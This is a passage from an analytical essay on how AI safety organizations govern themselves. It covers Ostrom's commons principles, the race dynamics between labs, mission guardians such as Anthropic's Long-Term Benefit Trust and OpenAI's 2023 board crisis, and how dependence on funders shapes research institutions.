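Debian, a free computer operating system, shows how such rules can work outside farming and fishing. Ian Murdock started it in 1993, and about a thousand volunteer developers now maintain it. Debian's commons is its reputation for reliability rather than its software, which copying doesn't use up. One careless developer can damage that reputation by breaking thousands of people's machines.

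In 1997 the developers adopted a social contract, promising to keep Debian free for anyone to use and change, and not to hide problems. They keep their list of known faults public, so any user can monitor them. They adopted a constitution in 1998.

As membership grew, the developers worried about whom they were letting in. They stopped admitting people in late 1999 and reopened in 2000 with a stricter procedure. Applicants must have an existing developer vouch for them, prove their identity, and answer questions about both the social contract and technical work.

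Any developer with five sponsors can call a vote. An option can win only if at least 1.5√*n* of the *n* developers prefer it to the default of taking no decision. With 1,000 developers, that means 48 people. Since 2003 a change to the social contract has also needed three supporters for every opponent.

Debian's developers made a mistake in 2004 even though a large majority agreed. They approved what the ballot called editorial amendments to the contract, which extended its promise of freedom to everything Debian distributed, not just programs. The release manager then pointed out that the next version would have to leave out a good deal of documentation and hardware support, so the developers held another vote and postponed the change until that version was out. In 2022 they addressed the hardware problem by amending the contract to let the official installer include some non-free code that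 many computers need. That was an adaptation, because the developers debated the reason openly, chose among several written alternatives and amended the contract before changing the practice.

Debian has a committee for technical disputes. In 2014 it split four to four over which program should start up the system, and the chairman broke the tie with his casting vote. Several committee members resigned later that year, and some dissenters copied Debian to launch a rival called Devuan. Account managers can warn, suspend or expel a developer for misconduct, and members can overrule them by vote.

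A single success proves little, especially one chosen because it lasted. Debian has no investors to satisfy, and its dissenters could leave with a complete copy of the work. Researchers who leave an AI company can't take its models or computers, so they need a fairer hearing inside the company than Debian's dissenters did.

### Questions for a safety organization

Each question below tests one of the principles, in Ostrom's order. The answers are invented.

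| Question | Passing answer | Failing answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who may make a safety claim in the organization's name? | Six named people, after another team has checked it | Anyone senior, including the sales staff |
| What does a researcher gain by checking a colleague's work? | Reviews count towards promotion, as papers do | Thanks, and a late project |
| Can the staff who apply a safety rule get it changed? | Twenty signatures oblige the board to reply in writing within a month | They can post in the suggestions channel |
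| Who checks that teams keep the rules, and who can dismiss the checker? | Outside evaluators, whom only the independent directors can dismiss | A manager who reports to the head of product |
| What happened to the last team that skipped a required test? | It ran the test before release, and a repeat would have cost its head the power to launch | Nothing, because the only penalty is dismissal |
| Who decides if two teams disagree about whether a model passed? | A panel of three, within a week, and the launch waits | The chief executive, after the launch |
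| Can a customer or investor set a safety rule aside? | No, and the contracts say so | The largest contract fixes a delivery date whatever the tests show |
| Which rules would work only if rivals kept them too? | The policy lists them, with what we do alone meanwhile | We support international cooperation |

An interviewer should ask both junior staff and managers the questions, and request the most recent example each time. The three communities in Maharashtra would all have passed if judged only on their written rules. Adding up the passes would be a mistake, because nobody has shown that the principles matter equally or that five are enough.

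Anthropic's arrangements for collective choice and monitoring show how much the details matter. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, describes a class of employee shares with votes "only on certain limited matters", a narrow form of collective choice. The company has gone further on monitoring. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) promised to give outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, ongoing access similar to that of employees, so that they could check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments and report incidents. He compared them with the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic accepted its evaluators voluntarily, however, and could dismiss them, which a bank can't do with its supervisors. Amodei wants governments to require other leading developers to accept such evaluators too.

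### Rules that one laboratory cannot keep alone

Even a well-governed laboratory may be unable to keep a rule that its rivals ignore. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI development. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan. This competitive problem is usually called a prisoner's dilemma, as in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

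Suppose two laboratories choose each month whether to develop AI slowly or to race. The invented numbers show what one of them gains.

| | Rival goes slowly | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory goes slowly | 3 | 0 |
| Laboratory races | 4 | 1 |

Racing earns one point more whatever the rival does. So both race and get 1 each, though both could have had 3.

They can do better through conditional cooperation, in which each goes slowly as long as the other does. Say that each laboratory will race for good once it catches the other racing. Let *k* be the number of months that cheating goes unnoticed, and δ the chance each month that the contest is still open a month later. A cheat earns 4 a month for *k* months and 1 a month afterwards, compared with a steady 3 for honesty. Cheating doesn't pay as long as

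δ^*k* ≥ (4 − 3)/(4 − 1) = 1/3

The agreement can survive a ten-month delay in detecting a cheat if δ is 0.9, but only a three-month delay if δ is 0.7 because one laboratory might soon pull too far ahead to catch. Faster progress in AI therefore requires faster monitoring, which is a strong argument for evaluators who work inside the companies.

The numbers are based on the assumption that a laboratory would most like to race while its rival goes slowly. A laboratory that feared losing control of its AI might prefer that both go slowly, and would then need only assurance that its rival was doing so. Judging by Amodei's essays, this appears to be Anthropic's position. A company that meant to cheat would say the same, so a company's willingness to be inspected is better evidence of its intentions than its essays are.

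OpenAI's 2018 charter, which *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes, commits it to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI before OpenAI does, and to help that project instead. But the charter names nobody to judge whether a rival is close enough or careful enough, and OpenAI has an interest in concluding that no rival qualifies.

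After dropping its promise to pause alone, Anthropic argued throughout 2026 that slowing the most advanced AI must be a joint effort. Its June essay, *When AI builds itself*, repeated the worry behind its February policy change, that less cautious developers would catch up. In September, Amodei proposed three steps. Anthropic would first admit evaluators on its own. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. In October, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) interpreted the company's prospectus as ruling out any unilateral slowdown beyond admitting evaluators.

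A month later Anthropic did a little more on its own, delaying its next model and saying it would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build later ones. Amodei himself had recommended 60 to 90 days (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Häggström compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, and the new promise to slowing to 85.

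A 14-day wait gives very little protection. It is more useful as an opening offer, since it is a small sacrifice and rivals can easily copy it. Amodei has said that the wait may grow. Anthropic could strengthen the offer by tying any increase to what rivals do, for instance by promising to wait 60 days once OpenAI and Google accept the same wait and let evaluators confirm it.

Competitors making any such agreement may lack the right to organize, which is Ostrom's seventh principle. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that American antitrust law might forbid a coordinated pause. There is good reason for suspicion, since companies that agree to hold back a product are often trying to raise its price. A proposal published by Lawfare calls for officials to state that they will weigh the benefits and harms of genuine safety cooperation instead of treating it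 as automatically illegal.

Even with permission, the companies might police themselves badly. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it. A limit on the pace of development can protect whichever company is already ahead, so rivals and the public have reason to want someone else to set it.

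In June, a critic quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* said there was no chance of a slowdown because Elon Musk, for one, would never agree. By September, Musk had responded favourably to Amodei's plan, and Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another. But endorsing a slower pace requires no sacrifice, and each laboratory can still wait for the others to start.

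Nested rules would let each level enforce what the level below can't. A company can make its own staff wait before using a new model, but only a government can make the company's competitors wait too. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei says he wants federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. Parts of the higher levels already exist. According to Amodei, a White House accord has encouraged the whole industry to take steps similar to embedding evaluators, and the United States has moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Neither government could use the hotline to check how fast the other's laboratories are going.

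## Deciding who can overrule investors and managers

Founders have to decide who has the final say when purpose and profit conflict. A laboratory has investors, and a chief executive who needs their money. If either can cancel a safety test the day before a launch, it hardly matters how well the staff designed the test. The villagers of Törbel could enforce their winter-feeding rule partly because they had no investors pressing them to graze more cows.

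An organization can appoint a mission guardian, a person or body that investors do not choose and that has the power to put the purpose ahead of profit. A guardian's strength depends on who appoints it, who can remove it, what it can block and what it can find out.

### Four bodies that can hold final control

| Body | Who appoints it | What it can block | Who can remove it | What it can find out |
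|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary company board | Shareholders | Any decision by managers | Shareholders | Anything in the company's records, if it asks |
| Self-renewing board | Its own members | Any decision by managers | Its own members, or a court after serious misconduct | The same |
| Foundation that owns the company | Usually the foundation's own board | A sale of the company, and the election of directors it dislikes | Usually the foundation's own board, or a regulator | What managers tell a large shareholder, unless the two boards share members |
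| Trust with special shares | Usually its existing trustees | Whatever its shares allow, often only the choice of directors | Whoever its founding documents name | Whatever its agreement with the company allows |

An ordinary board can block as much as any of the others, but shareholders who dislike a costly decision can elect different directors. Investors can't replace the members of a self-renewing board, but if those members misjudge the purpose or drift from it, nobody else can easily correct them.

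Foundations and trusts usually act indirectly. They choose directors, who instruct the chief executive, who instructs everyone else. A foundation or trust that hears about a dangerous product only from the managers who want to sell it may act too late, even if it has every legal power it needs.

### Companies that foundations own

The most encouraging evidence for guardians comes from Denmark, where foundations control several of the largest companies, including Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, has studied such companies since the 1990s. In 2004 he and Caspar Rose found that listed foundation-controlled companies performed at least as well as other listed companies. This was surprising because economists generally expect a company to be badly run if its controlling owner isn't seeking personal profit. In 2018 Thomsen and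 his colleagues reported that foundation-controlled companies also changed managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer than other Danish companies.

Campaigners for this kind of ownership often quote a survival rate of 60% after 40 years, compared with 10% for other companies. Those figures correspond to dissolution rates of 1.3% and 5.6% a year, a wider gap than the one between religious and secular communes.

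Much of the gap may come from which companies foundations come to own. J. C. Jacobsen started the Carlsberg brewery in 1847, set up the Carlsberg Foundation in 1876 and left it the brewery when he died in 1887. By then the business was 40 years old and very profitable. Founders rarely leave a foundation a company that is about to fail. A fair comparison would match each company with others that were the same age, size and profitability when the foundation took over. Takeovers also complicate the figures. A company bought by a rival usually disappears from the records, so a foundation that refuses to sell raises its company's survival rate even if it does nothing else well.

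Foundation ownership is also easier in these companies than it would be in an AI laboratory. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, point out that the bodies controlling Novo Nordisk and the chocolate maker Hershey have missions closely aligned with investors' interests. The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds about three-quarters of the company's votes and funds research and humanitarian work largely from the company's earnings. In October 2025 the company's chairman and six other directors stepped down after disagreeing with the foundation, which wanted to renew the board faster. The company had been falling behind competitors in weight-loss drugs, and a profit-seeking owner might have made the same demand.

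Hershey's controlling trust exists to support a school for children from poor families. In 2002 its trustees tried to sell the company so the school would no longer depend on one business. Pennsylvania's attorney general, fearing for jobs in the town, went to court to stop the sale, and the trustees gave up. The bitter dispute was over which charitable interest should come first, and higher profits would have helped the school either way.

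At an AI laboratory, by contrast, the most profitable decision may be the one the guardian exists to prevent. Some companies avoid the problem by having no outside investors, and Fried and Reiter give Bosch, Mozilla and Patagonia as examples. They know of only three companies that have both outside investors and a guardian whose mission conflicts sharply with those investors' interests: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic.

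### Ben & Jerry's against Unilever

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield started the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and mixed business with progressive causes. By 1999 its shares had lost nearly half their peak value. Unilever, a much larger consumer goods company, bought it in 2000 and agreed to an unusual arrangement to protect Ben & Jerry's social mission.

The new board had 11 seats. Unilever filled two of them, one with the chief executive it appointed. The other nine directors chose their own successors, and only a majority of the nine could remove one of them. Unilever controlled finance and operations. The board had primary responsibility for the social mission and the brand's integrity, and it could stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark in ways it reasonably judged inconsistent with that integrity.

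Unilever and the directors kept their quarrels private for two decades. The directors later said that in 2008 they had stopped Unilever from closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, a closure they thought would devastate the local economy. They also more than once considered suing Unilever.

Anuradha Mittal, who also ran a human rights nonprofit, became the board's chair in 2018. In July 2020 the board told managers to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements. The company's Israeli licensee, Avi Zinger, kept selling there. He had little choice, since Israeli law forbids a business to refuse customers because of where they live.

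On July 19, 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced, over Unilever's objections, that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive added a sentence promising that the company would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The directors had not approved that sentence and told NBC it did not reflect their position.

The announcement led to lawsuits and counter-boycotts, and at least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. In June 2022 Unilever settled with Zinger, whose licence the board had set out to end, by giving him permanent ownership of the rights he needed to make and sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories under its Hebrew and Arabic names.

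The directors sued Unilever in July 2022 and settled that December. Unilever promised $5 million over two years for human rights groups, subject to its reasonable consent, and agreed to buy almonds from Palestinian farmers. The two sides soon disagreed about the donations, and the directors sued again in November 2024. In June 2025 Unilever stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, saying the foundation's trustees had resisted an audit. By the end of the year Unilever had moved its ice cream brands into a separate company, Magnum. Ben & Jerry's then introduced term limits that forced Mittal out, and most of the independent directors left.

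Fried and Reiter call this outcome "double trouble" because, in their view, the guardians both harmed investors and achieved the opposite of what they wanted. The guardians' failure is hard to dispute, but the harm to investors is less certain. Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value around the time of the announcement, but it published disappointing results in the same week, and a news report that Fried and Reiter cite attributed the fall to rising commodity prices. New York's pension fund sold $111 million of shares in a company worth about $150 billion. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes the paper covers.

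The directors may also have drifted from the original mission. The company's articles described its social mission as "progressive" but "nonpartisan", and the priorities listed in 2000 included sustainable farming and support for nonprofits. Fried and Reiter argue that a position on Israel fell outside them. The directors could reply that the merger agreement let the mission's objectives evolve, as long as they stayed consistent with its history. Because the directors appointed one another, no outsider could settle the question by replacing them.

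The agreement's more basic fault was how it divided power. The directors could object to a licence, but Unilever owned the business and employed everyone who ran it. When the two sides stopped cooperating, Unilever could act first and argue in court afterwards.

### The five days at OpenAI

OpenAI's directors had much more legal power. In November 2023, the board of its nonprofit parent fully controlled the profit-making arm and chose its own members. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no board seat.

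On Friday, November 17, four of the six directors voted to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive and a fellow director. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them and gave no examples. Greg Brockman, the company's president, lost his place as board chairman and resigned within hours. Over the weekend, investors and senior staff pressed the directors to reverse the decision. The directors instead appointed Emmett Shear, an outsider, as interim chief executive. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them.

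By Monday, employees were signing a letter in which they threatened to accept Microsoft's offer unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 eventually signed. They included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier and now said he regretted it.

Altman was back as OpenAI's chief executive by the following Wednesday. Of the four directors who had voted against him, only Adam D'Angelo kept a seat. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024. Sutskever left the company that May and founded a rival.

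People still disagree about why the directors acted. Stokel-Walker (2026) notes in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that an independent review blamed a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety. Fried and Reiter think the directors acted at least partly because they believed the safety mission required it. The two explanations overlap, since directors who can't believe the chief executive's reports can't oversee safety either. Helen Toner, one of the four directors, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. According to Fortune (2026), former directors have also testified that Altman misled them.

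The staff's motives are just as hard to separate. Many admired Altman, and the directors had given them no convincing reason for removing him. Many also expected to sell shares in a planned deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, which would probably have collapsed if he had not returned. The staff could threaten to leave because Microsoft had offered them jobs. The directors legally controlled the company, but it was worth very little without its researchers.

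Fried and Reiter count this as a second case of double trouble, because the board nearly destroyed the company and several of its most safety-minded researchers later left to start ventures that could compete with it. The evidence that the board defeated its own aim is weaker here than at Ben & Jerry's. Some of those researchers might have left anyway, and nobody knows what Altman would have done if the directors had kept quiet. The directors lost, but the result was not obvious at the time. A commenter on a later essay about Anthropic pointed out that prediction markets put Altman's chance of an early return below 50% for much of the following days. Another replied that the traders may not have known how strong Microsoft's position was.

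The directors might have done better if they had told the staff on Friday what Altman had concealed and persuaded a respected insider to take over permanently. Both steps would have taken weeks to prepare, and it is hard to prepare in secret to fire someone who sits on the same board.

### How Anthropic divides its votes

Anthropic's founders also wanted a guardian, but they designed one that others could remove. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, which Anthropic published in 2023, describes a body of five trustees whose power to choose directors would grow. The trust could elect one of five directors at first and was entitled to elect four of seven by 2026.

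*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, lawyers who helped Anthropic design the trust, explains how it works. The company chose the first trustees, and the trustees now choose their successors after consulting the directors and the chief executive. Terms last one year so that the trustees frequently re-evaluate one another. The trustees receive advance notice of certain major decisions and can ask the company for any information reasonably suited to the trust's purpose, though the company can withhold some of it, for example to protect customers' secrets. If the trustees neglect their duty, the company or a group of large, long-standing shareholders can enforce the trust.

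In September 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company was asking shareholders to approve voting control for its founders. The prospectus Anthropic filed on October 26 sets out five classes of shares.

| Class | Who holds it | What its holders vote on | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the co-founders, among others | General matters, with at most 49.9% of the votes between them | Yes |
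| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election and removal of most directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

General matters include shareholder proposals and the election of the three directors the trust does not choose, so the founders and the trust together select the whole board.

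Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes two limits on the founders' share. If most of the founders can't agree on how to use it, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes, and it disappears if fewer than three of the seven remain in their joint company for 90 days. The founders can sell or give away their other shares without weakening it. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, so the seven together own roughly a tenth of Anthropic, and they have pledged to give most of that away.

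The trust's share has no expiry date. In late October 2026 the trust had one empty seat and four trustees: Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity and chairs the trust; Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees like these should be able to recognize a reckless business decision, but they would have to rely on somebody else's tests to recognize a dangerous model.

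Lichtenberg quotes Anthropic's warning to buyers in its 2026 share sale that they generally could not affect the outcome of any vote "regardless of how they vote". The warning evidently didn't deter them. On November 18, Anthropic priced the shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), above the $70 to $78 it had expected in *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed the day before. By the time the sale closed on November 20, investors had bought 1.127 billion shares for about $94 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Nobody can tell what they would have paid for shares with ordinary voting rights.

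### Who can end the trust

Morley and colleagues listed three ways to change the trust's powers. The trustees and the shareholders could agree to a change. The trustees and the directors could also agree to one, but only until the trust gained the right to elect most of the board, so this route is now closed. Finally, a supermajority of shareholders could act without the trustees' consent. The lawyers called this last route a failsafe for shareholders and said the required majority would grow as the technology became more powerful.

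They did not publish the percentages. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) read the company's charter as it stood shortly before the listing and found no clause that let shareholders override the trust. The writer concluded that any such power must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not made public.

The percentage required to end the trust matters a great deal now that the founders hold 50.1% of the general votes. If the rule counts all general votes together, outside shareholders could never reach even a simple majority without the founders. With a two-thirds threshold, the founders could end the trust with the support of a third of the other votes. With an 85% threshold, they would need about 70% of the other votes. If the rule counted each class of shares separately, the founders might also need the consent of the employees or the public.

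Mowshowitz read the prospectus and concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Stokel-Walker says the structure is very difficult to change because several groups must agree. Both can be right, since getting thousands of employees to vote against the trust would normally be hard but would be easy during a crisis like OpenAI's in November 2023.

### Three disputes at Anthropic

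Suppose a hedge fund buys a large block of Class A shares and wants Anthropic to release models sooner. It nominates candidates for the three board seats that the trust does not fill. The fund loses even if every other outside investor supports its candidates, because the founders have 50.1% of the votes. It could win those seats only if no four of the seven founders agreed, because the founders' votes would then follow the Class A votes. The trust would still choose the other four directors, so under these rules investors can't force a faster release unless the trust's directors agree to it.

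If the trustees thought a finished model was too dangerous to sell and Dario Amodei disagreed, they couldn't forbid its release. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the prospectus expressly denies them authority over daily management and strategy. They would have to persuade the directors they elected, or replace them with people who agreed. Four of the seven directors could then formally order a delay or dismiss the chief executive.

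In practice, the trust might not have won this dispute in October 2026. One of its four board seats had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the charter that loops read, the chief executive breaks a tie unless he has a conflict of interest. The empty seat gave Amodei, the chief executive, the deciding vote on an ordinary question such as a release date. The trustees could have fixed this by filling the seat, but they would have had to learn of the danger in time and find a suitable person before the launch. Their right to advance notice covers events such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else, which isn't the same as a launch.

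In a third dispute, the founders decide that the trust has become an obstacle and want to abolish it. Their 50.1% is not enough, because the rules require more than a bare majority according to every published account. If Mowshowitz is right, they win once the employees join them, so the outcome would depend on whom Anthropic had hired years before. The employees might refuse, and those who came because of safety probably would. But many employees also own shares, and at OpenAI nearly all the staff sided with the chief executive against the guardian.

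The balance changes again when the founders leave. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, once their share is gone, the trust has no equally powerful rival, and the board divides into three groups whose members serve three-year terms. A hostile buyer could then replace only some of the directors each year. But the trust would also be harder to correct if it made a mistake, so the unpublished terms for removing it will matter most after the people who wrote them have left.

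### Too weak, too strong, or on probation

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 note in the Harvard Law Review, argues that a mission's guardians will eventually give way to profit. Zach Stein-Perlman made a more specific argument about Anthropic in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. He wrote that if shareholders can abolish the trust whenever they dislike its decisions, the threat alone could keep the trustees from opposing them. He also suspected that Anthropic withheld the trust's terms because they would make it look weak.

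One reader objected that a body can have power despite tight legal and political limits, and that "powerless" would be fair only if a simple majority could overrule it. Another suggested that Anthropic might be hiding strong terms from nervous investors, but Stein-Perlman replied that the company's leaders sometimes boast of the trust's independence.

Stein-Perlman worried that Amazon and Google might control enough shares to remove the trust. That is less of a concern now that their Class N shares have no ordinary votes. The founders have replaced the investors as the people whose opposition would most threaten the trust. The founders are probably more committed to the purpose than Amazon is, but each founder's shares were worth about $20 billion at the offering price, and Dario Amodei runs the business that the trust is supposed to check.

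The trust has not publicly overruled Anthropic's managers. That fits Stein-Perlman's argument, but it would also be true if the trustees agreed with the managers or got their way in private. The directors of Ben & Jerry's say they saved the Waterbury factory without a public fight, so the absence of one is poor evidence either way. The trust could help outsiders tell the difference by publishing a yearly list of the trustees' objections and the result of each, delayed by a year to protect business secrets.

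Fried and Reiter fear instead that guardians may do too much, hurting investors without helping the mission. They call guardians "agents without principals" because nobody can dismiss them and no bonus can reward them for serving humanity well. They also share Anthropic's doubt that a company can do much good by holding back alone.

Fried and Reiter's warning is useful but rests on two failures with different causes. Ben & Jerry's directors did not control the business, while OpenAI's did but lost the staff's support. Neither board would have served its mission better if investors could have dismissed it, and with that power, Unilever's investors would probably have dismissed Ben & Jerry's board long before 2021. Fried and Reiter's "kill switch" protects investors from a reckless guardian but does not by itself make the guardian's decisions wiser.

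The trust's designers take a middle position, describing the trust as a "modest experiment" in which shareholders can correct a bad guardian, with the bar for doing so rising as experience accumulates. As Anthropic's own lawyers, they could be expected to approve of it. The idea is still sensible for a new, untested kind of body, provided that outsiders can see the rules and the results, since other founders could otherwise learn very little from it.

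The two failures may also have a common source, which is giving a guardian only drastic powers. Let *p* be the guardian's estimate of the chance that a danger is real, *L* the loss if it is real and the guardian does nothing, and *C* the cost of acting on a false alarm. Doing nothing has an expected cost of *pL*, and acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*. The guardian should act when

*p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*)

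Suppose *L* is 100. If the guardian can only dismiss the chief executive and risk losing the whole company, *C* may also be 100, and it should wait until it is more than 50% sure. If it can delay a release by a month, with *C* at 5, it should act when it is about 5% sure. A guardian with only the drastic power will ignore many warnings and then, if it does act, do enormous damage. People will call it too weak while it waits and too strong once it acts. The formula assumes that either action would prevent the loss, which overstates the case for delay, because a month only gives the guardian time to find out more.

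Founders could therefore let a guardian postpone a release for a fixed period without anyone's consent, a limited number of times a year. The guardian would also need a technical adviser whom the chief executive can't dismiss, and enough money to pay lawyers if the company cuts off its budget. Unilever, for example, allegedly stopped paying the Ben & Jerry's directors during their first lawsuit.

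The guardian can also rehearse. Once a year, on a Friday evening, somebody could give it a made-up warning about an unreleased model. By Monday it should be able to get the test results, gather enough members for a valid vote, name an acting chief executive if it needs one, and draft an explanation that the staff would believe.

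## Funding the research without changing its purpose

A guardian can safely order a delay only if the organization can pay its bills while it waits. If its money comes from a funder who wants the product released, that funder may be able to get the order reversed even without a vote.

### How a payer gains influence

Pfeffer and Salancik's *The External Control of Organizations* (1978) sets out the theory of resource dependence. An organization needs things it can't produce itself, such as money, skilled staff and equipment, and whoever supplies them gains some influence over what it does. AcaWiki's summary of the book lists the conditions that increase a supplier's influence: the resource is important, few others control it, and the supplier is free to decide who gets it. A laboratory can't work without electricity, but the power company has no influence over the research because it must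 serve anyone who pays. A foundation that pays half the laboratory's salaries does have influence, because it can stop whenever it likes.

*More than a Metaphor* (Wry, 2013) describes resource dependence as arguably the most comprehensive of several organizational theories that appeared in the 1970s. Its breadth makes it easy to misuse, because people can explain almost any decision afterward by pointing to a supplier who wanted it. It is more useful for working out in advance which demands an organization could refuse without serious harm.

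To refuse a funder's demands without cutting any work, an organization needs enough reserves to cover that funder's share of the budget until it finds a replacement. If the funder pays 60% of the budget and replacing it takes 18 months, the organization needs reserves worth nearly 11 months of its total spending. If four funders pay 15% each, covering the loss of any one of them for 18 months takes less than three months' worth.

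The advantage disappears if all four funders leave together, as they might if they made their money in the same industry. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, the staff of its charitable Future Fund resigned within days and warned that the fund probably couldn't pay many of the grants it had promised. Some AI safety groups had been counting on that money.

| Source of money | How the payer can press | How soon it hurts |
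|---|---|---|
| Endowment | Donors attach conditions to the gift, but have little hold afterwards | Years, and usually because markets fell |
| Grants | The foundation or agency declines to renew | When the grant ends, often after one to three years |
| Contracts | The client specifies the work and can take the next contract elsewhere | Weeks to years, depending on the contract |
| Parent company | Its executives cut the budget, reassign staff or close the laboratory | At the next budget, or at once |
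| Product revenue | Customers buy less or switch to a rival | Days, if they pay by use |
| Equity | Investors vote, refuse to buy more shares, or sell and lower the price | At the next funding round, or daily once the shares trade publicly |

Most organizations have several of these sources, and it matters which source funds which work. A laboratory that pays its safety testers from an endowment and its sales staff from revenue can keep all its testers when it loses a customer.

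### Five research organizations and their payers

The Institute for Advanced Study shows how much an endowment can do to protect a research organization's purpose. Its donors, Louis Bamberger and his sister Caroline Bamberger Fuld, first meant to found a medical school in Newark, but the education reformer Abraham Flexner persuaded them to pay for pure scholarship instead. They began with $5 million. From 1946, the mathematician John von Neumann built one of the first modern computers there, largely with money from the armed forces and the Atomic Energy Commission. Many of his colleagues thought engineers had no place at the institute, and it ended the project after he died in 1957. It could hardly have done so if it had depended on military contracts for its income.

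The institute lost an early lead in computing because it kept to its purpose. The physicist Richard Feynman, who turned down a post there, thought that scholars without students or other duties could run out of ideas and have nothing to push them toward new ones. An endowment frees an organization from the pressure to please a funder, but the organization also loses any useful warning the funder might have given.

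The American air force set up RAND, a research institute in California, in 1946 as a project inside the Douglas Aircraft Company. RAND became an independent nonprofit in 1948, partly because an aircraft maker could not credibly advise on which aircraft to buy. The air force paid for nearly all of RAND's early work but let its researchers choose many of their own questions. In the 1950s they reported that the air force's overseas bomber bases were dangerously exposed to attack, and the air force eventually changed its plans.

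RAND's relationship with the air force soured in the 1960s, when RAND analysts joined the office of the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, and used their methods to challenge air force projects. RAND also began to take work from that office, so the air force was helping to fund its own critics. RAND then looked for other clients and moved into social policy, including a large experiment that randomly assigned families to different health insurance plans. The wider work fitted its charter, which covers the public welfare as well as the security of the United States.

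Even after RAND gained more clients, it still relied on secret documents that only the Pentagon could provide. After Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers in 1971 from a copy kept at RAND, the defense secretary had the air force take custody of the institute's secret documents. New funders can also raise new suspicions about influence. In 2023 RAND accepted more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about dangerous AI, and Politico reported worries that the foundation was gaining influence over American AI policy.

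AT&T, a monopoly that ran most of the American telephone system, founded Bell Labs with its equipment maker in 1925. Regulators let AT&T count research as a cost of telephone service, so customers, who had no other telephone company to choose, paid a little for it in every bill. That income supported the invention of the transistor in 1947 and Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication in 1948.

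Bell Labs' scientific freedom depended on AT&T's telephone monopoly, which nobody at the laboratory could protect. Under an antitrust settlement, AT&T gave up its local telephone companies on January 1, 1984, and its researchers now worked for a business with serious competitors. In 1996 AT&T put most of Bell Labs into a new equipment company, Lucent, whose sales collapsed a few years later. By 2008 Lucent's merged successor was withdrawing from basic physics. Bell Labs still exists as part of Nokia, and it is debatable whether it drifted from its purpose at all, since that purpose had always been to serve a communications business.

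The Howard Hughes Medical Institute moved closer to its stated purpose over time. The industrialist Howard Hughes founded it in 1953 for medical research, made himself the sole trustee and gave it all the shares of Hughes Aircraft, a large defense contractor. Many people thought the institute was mainly a way to avoid tax. In 1975 its budget was about $4 million. Hughes died the next year without naming a successor, and a long legal fight followed. In 1984 a Delaware court appointed eight trustees, who sold Hughes Aircraft to General Motors in 1985 for about $5.2 billion.

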